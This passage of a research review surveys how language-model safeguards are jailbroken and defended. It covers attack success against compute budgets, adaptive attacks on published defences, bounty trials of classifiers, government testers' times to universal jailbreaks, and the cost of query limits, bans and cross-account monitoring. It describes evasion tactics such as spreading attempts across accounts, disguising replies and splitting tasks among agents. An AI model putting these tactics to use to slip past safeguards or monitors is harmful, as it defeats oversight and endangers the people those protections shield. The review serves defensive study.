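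Boreiko and colleagues also reached the opposite conclusion from Wang's team about which kind of attack is best. Across ten open-weight models, random search succeeded on an average of 89% of requests, compared with 28% for GCG and 13% for PAIR. It also used the fewest FLOPs. They then added a filter that blocks text with very rare word combinations but lets through 99.9% of ordinary text, and adapted each attack to it. Random search still succeeded on 82% of requests.

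The two studies may disagree less than it appears from their summaries. The random search in Boreiko's study wraps the request in a hand-written template before changing any tokens, so it combines optimisation with a ready-made jailbreak. That doesn't explain why GCG also beat PAIR. The ranking most likely depends at least as much on each attack's implementation as on its family.

### A stronger attacker model

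The search attacks all used Qwen2.5 7B as the attacker model in the main experiment. Five of the seven did much worse on OpenAI's two open-weight gpt-oss models than on Llama, so a better attacker model might have helped more than extra steps.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) tests more than 500 pairs of attacker and target models, using attacks in which one model imitates a human red-teamer. More capable models were better attackers. Attack success followed an S-shaped curve as the capability gap between the two models changed, and it dropped sharply once the target became more capable than the attacker.

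On such a curve, the odds of success change by a constant factor for each unit of the capability gap. Suppose the odds are even when attacker and target are equally capable, and each unit in the target's favour divides them by 4.5. The success rate then falls from 50% to 18% after one unit and to 5% after two. Upgrading the attacker by one unit would add 32 percentage points to a success rate of 18%, but only 13 to a rate of 5%.

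If the pattern holds, people with fixed abilities will find it harder to break each new generation of models, and each new open-weight model will make older systems easier to attack. Both predictions rest on a correlation. Capable models have usually had more safety training, so a target may resist because of that training rather than its capability. The tests also cover only attacks that persuade the target through conversation. GCG and random character changes don't require a capable attacker, so the curve doesn't apply to them.

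### When the defender spends more too

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) compared the computation an attacker uses for a search with the computation a defender uses for adversarial training. In each round of training, the defender attacks the current model, adds the attacked examples to the training data, and trains again. The researchers mostly used classifiers, such as spam filters, built from language models with 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. They chose classifiers because success is clearly defined for them: an attack succeeds if it makes the classifier change a correct answer.

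More search steadily raised the attack success rate, both before and after adversarial training. But five rounds of training still cut the rate from above 90% to below 20% on several tasks.

For the spam filters, Howe and colleagues plotted the attack computation A needed to keep GCG at a 2% success rate against the training computation D. On log-log axes, the relation is close to a straight line, so

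A = k·D^s

For every model size, the slope s was below 1. If s were 0.5 and a defender used 100 times as much compute for training, the attacker would need only ten times as much. An attacker who also had 100 times as much compute would therefore gain a large advantage.

The slope doesn't account for how often each side has to spend computation. The defender trains a model once, while the attacker in this experiment ran a new search for every message. Before adversarial training, an attack that used a millionth of the model's original training computation per message succeeded 50% of the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, as much as the attacker would spend on ten messages, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. A defender in this position can tolerate a poor slope for a long time, unless the attacker finds a universal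 jailbreak and so also needs to search only once.

Larger models helped the defender, because the same share of computation spent on training forced the attacker to spend a larger share on the search. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model will eventually take more computation than defending it. The trend comes from one task and one attack, on models far smaller than today's leading ones.

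The training also protected models mainly against the kind of attack it used. Models trained on attacks that add text at the end of a message gained some resistance to text inserted shortly before the end, and larger models gained more. No model size reliably resisted text added at the beginning. An attacker can therefore sometimes avoid a search that needs more computation by putting the text in a different part of the message.

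### Spending on reasoning instead of training

The defender can also use more computation by letting the model reason for longer when it answers. Zaremba and colleagues showed that this protects OpenAI's reasoning models against many attacks, and they also devised new attacks aimed specifically at such models.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same benefit in smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it consistently made the models less robust, because longer reasoning has more places for harmful content to appear. If each token of reasoning had a one-in-10,000 chance of starting a harmful passage, the chance of at least one such passage would be about 10% in 1,000 tokens and 63% in 10,000.

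Hiding the model's reasoning helps but may not be enough. Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker may be able to extract the hidden reasoning, and that a model which uses tools while it reasons can be vulnerable even if nobody reads its reasoning.

In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra computation at answering time increased robustness most in models that were already robust. The proposed explanation is that a model can apply its safety instructions to an attack only if the parts of the attack resemble something in its training data. If so, a provider who wants to benefit from longer reasoning should first train the model on attacks.

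A provider pays for adversarial training once, but pays for longer reasoning on every query. If one query in 10,000 is an attack, the provider also pays for longer reasoning on the 9,999 harmless ones, unless it can tell which queries need it.

More computation doesn't consistently favor either the attacker or the defender. In Howe's experiments, with a fixed model and a known form of attack, the attacker gained more when both sides used more computation. A larger model or longer hidden reasoning can shift the advantage to the defender, but the attacker can regain it by using a form of attack that the defender hasn't trained for.

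### Twelve published defences, tested again

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of old attacks, or against a standard search not adapted to it. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

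The budgets were moderate. In one method, Nasr's attacker model had five attempts per session and 32 sessions per request, and the researchers updated its weights based on the results. It succeeded on every HarmBench request against a model defended by circuit breaking. Hughes and colleagues had tried up to 10,000 random changes per request against the same kind of defence and succeeded on only 52% of requests. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Nasr's attacker also received scores based on the target's token probabilities.

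Another method was a genetic search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of a prompt injection, with up to 800 queries to the system under attack. The test scenarios came from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office work and finds hostile instructions in the material it reads. These are some of the results for two models from 2025:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini, search | Median queries |
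| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Marking which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| PromptGuard, a classifier | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| MELON, a second run for comparison | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search broke the undefended model in three quarters of the scenarios. A tester who used only the fixed attack would have wrongly judged the undefended model secure.

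The medians cover only searches that succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect. Still, a defence that raises the median from 13 queries to 46 delays an attacker very little. PIGuard, the strongest of the classifiers, also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

The search also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. Against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B, it succeeded 76% of the time without this knowledge and 95% with a full description of the defence.

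Nasr's team gave the attacker generous access. When they attacked classifiers, the search received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt, which gives an attacker much more information than a refusal does. The search could also run the victim's system hundreds of times. Someone who plants text on a web page can't normally do that, and would need a copy of the system or a similar one to practise on. The researchers say they wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken, not how hard it was. They think a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

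The searches mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, although they could use up to 800. Results varied a lot from run to run, so the researchers expect, though they didn't test it, that several parallel searches would do better than one long one, and that a larger budget spent this way would also break GPT-5 Mini most of the time.

On 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. Hundreds of people took part, so the group had many independent starting points, while the search had one. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

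## Evidence from deployed systems, bug bounties and public contests

AI companies recruit outsiders, like the hundreds of people in Nasr and colleagues' comparison, to attack their products' safeguards, often for prize money. Unlike most laboratory experiments, these trials test real safeguards against motivated attackers. But nobody assigns the attackers to systems at random, estimates of their effort are rough, and the company usually decides what to publish.

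### Two trials of Anthropic's classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe two classifiers that Anthropic used to safeguard Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model had written from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

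Anthropic tested an early version with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They had to find one method that got the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards.

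None of the 113 reports met that standard, although nine answered more than six questions. When the researchers required answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report answered more than five. The questions also differed a lot in difficulty, with four reports answering the hardest and more than 30 answering the easiest.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a second trial to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic reported the results on its web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which it updated after the trial.

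| | Early bounty | Public trial |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours | More than 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline case |
| Money paid | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the first five days of Anthropic's public trial, nobody got the model to answer all eight questions. Four entrants did so in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had used a universal jailbreak and that another's was a borderline case. In the borderline case, the prompt had to include parts of the answer to the last question.

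We can't tell from the two trials whether the classifiers got better or worse, because too much else changed. The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, which made it far too strict for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues later built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and no single jailbreak got answers to all ten test questions. The public trial probably used something close to this version.

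In some ways, both trials were easier than a real attack. In the public trial, a program told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker with no expertise might have to try out the instructions to discover that they were wrong. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. Normally, it could investigate users who kept triggering them and fix weaknesses as they appeared.

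The scoring had flaws too. Many of the best reports in the early bounty exploited the grader, either by making the question so innocent that the answer was hardly dangerous or by getting very long answers that earned points for their length. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged a reply. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had worked, although an attacker would still have received the text.

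### Why hours survived are not a bound

Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of λ per hour, and that each discovery is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in T hours is then

e^(−λT)

If discoveries averaged one per 1,000 hours, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. Under these assumptions, the early bounty is reasonable evidence that the rate was below one per 1,000 hours, but not that it was zero. If the true rate was one per 3,700 hours, as the public trial might suggest, the early bounty had a 44% chance of finding nothing. A single discovery also leaves the rate very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about one per 660 hours to one per 146,000 hours.

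The hours are estimates. Sharma's team counted the blocks of time in which each person used the system and adjusted the total using participants' own reports. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and they warn that self-reports may have made it too high. For the public trial, Anthropic counted 339 participants, which is also the number of people who passed the first question, so the count, and perhaps the hours, may leave out people who did not pass it.

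A larger problem is that hours aren't interchangeable. Spread across 183 people, 3,000 hours averages about 16 hours each. That tests whether any of them could find an attack in about two working days, but not what one expert could do in a year. The total also counts beginners' and experts' hours equally, although experts might make nearly all of the discoveries.

The collective total is also a poor estimate of the successful attacker's effort. If one person in 300 finds a jailbreak after 30 hours of work, the trial may record thousands of hours per discovery, even though the finder worked for only 30. Anyone who gets a copy needs only minutes. A certificate would have to cover every prompt within the budget, including those no participant thought of.

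Sharma and colleagues argue that even partial protection helps against someone who needs many answers in a row. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer for each step of a dangerous process, a figure based on their most successful tester. The chance of getting detailed answers for all of ten steps would then be 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and that the attacker can't retry failed steps. A second independent try at each failed step would raise the chance to 0.84¹⁰, or about 17%.

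### The 2026 successor

After the first trials, Anthropic's testers found two ways past the original design. Some attackers scattered a request among harmless material so that the classifier checking the prompt missed it. Others had the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the classifier checking the reply did not receive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt.

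This took more compute, so the developers added a lightweight first check. In the final version, a linear probe (a simple formula applied to the model's internal activations) scores every exchange with almost no extra compute. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

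Bounty participants attacked four versions, again with eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues call a flaw high-risk if one attack gets answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's to more than five of the eight questions. A universal jailbreak must do this for all eight.

| System | Queries | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the bounty | Computing cost | Traffic refused |
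| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers, small then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is large and well supported, but the gain in security is harder to establish because testers found so few flaws. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the original pair, testers would have expected to find 3.7 high-risk flaws in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The comparison with the plain exchange classifier is even weaker evidence, because that system's rate predicts only 1.75 flaws and finding one is unremarkable. The trials also differed in their questions, their rewards and the models being protected.

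The total hours testers spend on a bounty can far exceed the time one attacker needs. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system's bounty, but the person who found the high-risk flaw needed 30. The four universal jailbreaks against the original pair took an average of 27 hours each, according to the people who found them. The one against the exchange classifier took 100 hours.

A bounty that finds no universal jailbreak can be misleading. Participants in the third system's bounty sent 569,000 queries without finding one, but expert testers outside the bounty then found several. Cunningham and colleagues report that this took substantial effort and automated tools. No universal jailbreak has been found in the final system, but fewer people have attacked it, with about a third as many queries.

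Some attacks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions through two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguise the reply. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A classifier that forces attackers to use such clumsy disguises is therefore somewhat useful even when they get past it. But one jailbreak reduced accuracy much less than the other, so attackers may be able to find a third that reduces it even less.

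Queries are cheap. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If each attempt used 1,000 tokens each way, 198,000 attempts would cost about $9,500, much less than the cost of 1,736 hours of skilled work. Time and skill therefore probably limit manual attacks more than the price of queries does.

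### Expert time to a universal jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading developers' safeguards with their cooperation. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers systems released up to October 2025, states that its experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they had tested. Under these attacks, the systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards.

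The effort increased, at least for some systems. These are the institute's published times, from that report and later statements:

| System | Kind of request | Expert time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A leading system from 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| One model described in December 2025 | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
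| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |

The claim that jailbreaking has become 40 times harder comes from the first two rows, which compare only two systems and measure different work. The expert in the 10-minute case found and applied a weakness that was already public, so that figure excludes the time it took to discover the weakness. In the 7-hour case, the expert had to invent a new attack. Once someone publishes that attack, the next person may need only ten minutes unless the developer has fixed the weakness.

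The third and fourth rows come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies of the institute, who attributed the difference to companies' investment in safeguards against a narrow set of biological requests. A model can therefore look robust in a developer's report and still be easy to jailbreak on other subjects. The trends report also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, while specialists needed many hours to jailbreak others.

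The Decoder reports that the institute's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Testing before release often has this limit, because developers fix the system after it is tested and release the changed version.

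AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. According to the security company Penligent, the model's system card (a developer's report on a model's tests and risks) states that AISI found them in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. In the card, OpenAI states that the new cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than before. This doesn't mean that the attack success rate fell tenfold, because a broader filter blocks more activity of every kind. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards also hinder harmless users.

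The times that official testers report probably understate how long an outsider would need. When the institute tested OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, let it read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and switched off some safeguards and enforcement so that testers could examine the parts separately. An ordinary attacker has none of this access and may lose their account. However, outsiders can outnumber the institute's small team, and they have no deadline.

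### Attacks priced in dollars

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, compared four leading models by estimating how much an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by a factor of more than 100. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost much less.

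The result for GPT-5.6 can be reconciled with AISI's success within hours, even though a few hours of an expert's time costs less than $14,000. AISI attacked pre-release versions with privileged access, and OpenAI then blocked the attacks AISI had found. FAR.AI's figure also depends on which attacks it tried. A better attack could suddenly lower the price, as in the laboratory studies that compared attacks by computation.

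Old attacks seem to work less often on new models. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme for AI models, ran a catalogue of known jailbreaks against three successive Claude models. It found 130 that worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access before testing finished. A fixed catalogue favours newer models because their developers have had time to train against it. Nasr and colleagues found that defences which stop old attacks often fail against adapted ones.

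### Contests and developers' own figures

A public contest can compare models under the same rules, which a bounty run by one company can't. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a large contest with AISI in which people tried to make AI agents break their instructions. AISI then compared how often a selection of the successful attacks worked on different models. General capability, measured by a test of scientific knowledge, explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

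This is hard to reconcile with *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, where attack success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The contest's attackers were people, not models, and replaying selected attacks doesn't measure how long a person would need to find a new one for each target. Still, the contest provides no evidence that models will become hard to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. The institute attributes the differences between models mainly to the effort developers put into safeguards.

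A provider deciding on a limit would want to know how success rises between one attempt and 100, and developers' reports differ greatly in how much they reveal about this. VentureBeat compared three of them in March 2026:

| Developer and model | Prompt injection success rates | Rates by number of attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Published for each setting, from 0% to 78.6% | Published for 1 to 200 attempts |
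| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | Benchmark scores only | Not published |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Relative improvements only | Not published |

If the success rate followed the Best-of-N curve between the two rates given earlier for Opus 4.6 without safeguards (17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200), it would be about 48% after 10 attempts and 73% after 100. These estimates are interpolated, and the two rates can't confirm the curve's shape because a curve with two free parameters can fit any two points. The 10-attempt estimate does agree with the finding in the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that about half of prompt injections succeed within ten attempts.

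The low end of Anthropic's range is zero, so injection can fail against a model in one setting and succeed in most cases against the same model in another. A single success rate for the model would therefore mean little. A relative improvement is even less informative, because halving the success rate could mean going from 80% to 40% or from 0.2% to 0.1%, and only the second would leave a provider free to allow many attempts.

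Newer announcements report progress but don't show how much repeated attempts would help an attacker. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. These figures are averages over single attempts, before any safeguard classifier steps in. For prompt injection, Anthropic reports that attacks on Mythos 5 had the lowest success rate yet seen on a benchmark run by Gray Swan.

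### The Fable 5 dispute

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals because of one reported jailbreak. Anthropic had just released both models. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company could comply only by disabling them for every customer.

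The reported jailbreak was of Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, but approved users can use its cyber abilities without a jailbreak.

Anthropic's argument depends on the difference between universal and narrow jailbreaks. It defines a universal jailbreak as a method that broadly bypasses the safeguards and unblocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Testers from the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic had not found one in thousands of hours of testing, although Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would. A narrow jailbreak gets some cyber information in specific circumstances, and Anthropic thinks every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to this kind.

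According to Anthropic, the disputed method essentially amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration the company reviewed, the method turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without any jailbreak.

"Narrow" here describes the kind of help the jailbreak unlocks, not how many targets an attacker could use it on. If the same request worked on any codebase, an attacker who only wanted to find software flaws might not need a more universal jailbreak. Defenders make the same request, so a classifier has trouble blocking it without also blocking ordinary maintenance. How serious the jailbreak is therefore depends on whether the model would also find new and severe flaws this way, which the demonstration Anthropic describes doesn't show.

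The government's side is less well documented. Anthropic says the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. Tom's Hardware reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the jailbreak. It also cites a person close to the White House who told the news site Semafor that Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, had told the government about the jailbreak. Amazon did not confirm this.

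Separately, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator publicly announced a jailbreak of Fable 5 shortly after its release, and 0DIN describes that announcement as the immediate cause of the order. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, also treated the safeguards as broken. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic responded to a researcher's public claim to have jailbroken the model. The company concluded that some of the examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information from public sources.

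When security researchers say a model "was jailbroken", they may mean that it produced one output it should have refused. Anthropic's bounties set a stricter standard, under which an attack that got answers to seven of eight questions would not have counted as a universal jailbreak. Nearly every model is jailbroken within days by the looser standard, but Fable 5 had not been jailbroken by the stricter one. Neither standard measures how much harm an attacker could do. After restoring access, Anthropic published a draft framework for rating the severity of jailbreaks.

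*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the disputed technique in more than 99% of cases. It is unclear from this figure whether a persistent attacker could get through by resending the same prompt or would have to reword it.

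## What query limits, account bans and monitoring across queries achieve

The formulas for repeated attempts assume that the provider lets the attacker keep trying. But when the provider of a hosted model blocks an attempt, it has several ways to make further attempts slower or more expensive.

| Control | Effect on the attacker | Cost to other users |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on prompt length | Rules out many-shot prompts and long padding, but not short attacks | Long documents no longer fit |
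| Rate limit | Spreads attempts over more time or more accounts | Slows heavy users |
| Ban after flagged attempts | Adds the price of a new account to a failure | Wrongly flagged users lose access |
| Identity check | Makes new accounts harder to get | Less privacy, and no access without the right documents |
| Detection of related queries | Can expose an attack that looks harmless one query at a time | The provider stores and compares more of what users write |
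| Quick patching | Shortens the useful life of a jailbreak | Each update may block new kinds of harmless request |

A rate limit does little to slow an attacker if accounts are cheap to open and replace. At 100 queries a day per account, 10,000 attempts take 100 days on one account but one day on 100 accounts.

### What a ban costs the attacker

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that the provider's monitor flags it as suspicious with probability d, and that it otherwise fails without consequences. The first flag closes the account. The attacker uses each account until it produces either a success or a flag, and the chance that the success comes first is

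p/(p + d)

With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.1, this is about 0.1%. The attacker needs an average of about 1,000 accounts per success, which cost about $10,000 at $10 each.

With bans, the attacker still makes 10,000 attempts per success, but each account lasts only about ten attempts. The only added expense is replacing the account after each of the thousand flagged attempts. At Fable 5.2's prices, 10,000 attempts with 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens each would cost about $480, so the accounts cost about 20 times as much as the queries.

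*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) gives a more general formula for attacks on systems such as filters for indecent images:

cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged

Q_total is the total number of queries, c₀ is the base price per query, Q_flagged is the number of flagged queries, and c_flagged is the extra loss from each flag. In the example above, c_flagged is the $10 price of a new account. An identity check raises c_flagged.

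Attackers can also lose time to bans. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could measure this loss. Testers who attack the safeguards keep their accounts, but the developer adds a penalty to their recorded time whenever a real user would have been banned. The developer bases the penalty on how long a separate team takes to get past the identity checks. If a replacement account took five hours to obtain, 1,000 bans would add 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. That might deter an attacker more than the $10,000 would, since the paper's definition of a novice attacker allows for a budget of up to $30,000.

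### What breaks the calculation

The result depends as much on d, the chance that an attempt is flagged, as on p, the chance that it succeeds. An attacker who finds wordings that the monitor flags only once in 1,000 attempts has a 9% chance of success per account and needs about 11 accounts, or $110. But unflagged failures still cost money. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises earlier "stealthy" attacks for sending millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones. At $1.50 per 1,000 queries, a million queries cost $1,500, as much as 150 accounts at $10 each.

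*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. This is true only if the defender connects them. If an attacker spreads 300 flagged queries over 300 accounts, a defender who reviews each account separately will see only one suspicious query per account.

The formula also assumes that p stays the same, but an attacker can use what they learned from one account on the next. Suppose that p starts at 0.0001 and doubles after every 1,000 attempts. The attacker then has an even chance of success after about 3,000 attempts and 300 accounts. Without learning, the attacker would need about 6,900 attempts and 690 accounts to have the same chance.

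A universal jailbreak lowers the attacker's cost per answer, because the attacker pays for the search only once. If finding it costs $10,000 and it works on 500 requests, the search costs $20 per answer. Bans make a jailbreak more expensive to find, but they hardly affect its reuse if it usually works and is rarely flagged.

### Detecting related queries to image classifiers

Researchers have studied monitoring across queries longest on image classifiers. An attacker sends the classifier many nearly identical versions of a picture, searching for changes that are too small for a person to notice but make the classifier mislabel it. A stateful defence records past queries and looks for such a series.

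Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, combined monitoring across queries with account bans. Their defence compares each new image with the 50 most similar ones from the same account and closes the account if the average distance to them is too small. They set the threshold so that about 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger it. Two standard attacks still succeeded every time, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 detections, each of which would have closed one of the attacker's accounts. The best attack they designed against their own defence succeeded 76% of the time and needed 97 accounts.

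They also estimated the cost of avoiding detection on a single account by sending enough unrelated images to push the earlier ones out of the record. If the provider stored 10,000 queries per account, this would cost about $1,500 per mislabelled picture, compared with $20 without the defence. But if accounts cost $10, the attacker could instead buy 97 of them for $970.

Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, rejected account bans because attackers can share partial progress between accounts and a ban makes each false alarm more serious. Instead, their defence compares every image with recent ones from all accounts and refuses close matches. It detected most attacks within two to six queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

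These results did not hold up when Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, tested four stateful defences, including these two, with attacks adapted to them. Standard attacks again never succeeded against Blacklight, but the best adapted attack succeeded 99% to 100% of the time on each of three image collections. The defences added between less than $1 and about $18 to the attacker's query fees. Feng and colleagues think the defences fail because each refusal reveals something about which queries the defence treats as similar.

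Six attacks needed between 2 and 21 accounts each against the ban-based defence. The defence can't detect an attack until it has seen about 50 similar images, so an account lasts about 50 queries, and these attacks needed far fewer queries than the ones from 2019. The attacks that needed only 2 or 3 accounts could succeed with any wrong label. Chen and colleagues had mostly tested attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label, which is harder.

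A stricter threshold for Blacklight also failed to stop the adapted attacks. Each still succeeded more than 63% of the time, while the false-alarm rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. A service that receives a million images a day would wrongly refuse 9,000 of them instead of 2,000.

### Monitoring language models

Related jailbreaks can be harder to recognise than related pictures, because an attacker can reword a request completely. Monitoring can fail badly even within one conversation. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that adds up harmfulness scores across turns and raises an alarm when the total gets too high. Of 6,000 conversations, 2,526 ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor raised an alarm in 306 of these (12%) and in 523 of the other 3,474 (15%).

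An alarm was therefore slightly less likely in a conversation that ended in a jailbreak. Some of the 523 may have been failed attacks, which a provider would also want to detect. Still, bans based on this monitor would have missed most of the successful attackers. According to the paper, this is because each message in a role-play attack is polite, and the harm lies in the framing that the messages build together.

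An attacker can also spread the pieces over several accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 case in which attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against thirty victims. The attackers divided the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, and Anthropic identified it by combining evidence from separate sessions.

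Brown's team built an attack in which one model divides a hacking exercise among copies of a stronger model without telling them the purpose. A monitor that read one conversation at a time caught nearly every attack carried out in a single conversation, but only about 20% of those split across several.

The monitor they propose groups similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to refuse the latest one. About 99% of requests take hardly any longer than before. These are some of the results, where a "campaign" is one distributed attack:

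| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The improvement is modest, and a campaign counts as caught in the test if the monitor refuses any one of its harmful requests, even though the attacker might complete the rest. Real traffic also probably contains far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. At the error rate in the last two rows, 14,700 of every million harmless conversations would include a wrongful refusal.

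Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user IDs and knowing exactly how it worked. They found that changing their vocabulary could scatter an attack over several groups and delay its detection, and the team then made this harder to do. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because testers kept reusing variants of the same attack after switching accounts. Carrying a promising prompt over to a new account therefore saves an attacker attempts but gives the provider a way to link the two accounts.

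In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that automated search, run on accounts exempt from bans, had defeated two deployed classifiers. The search took 660,000 queries and cost $330 for Anthropic's classifier, and took 800,000 queries and cost $210 for OpenAI's.

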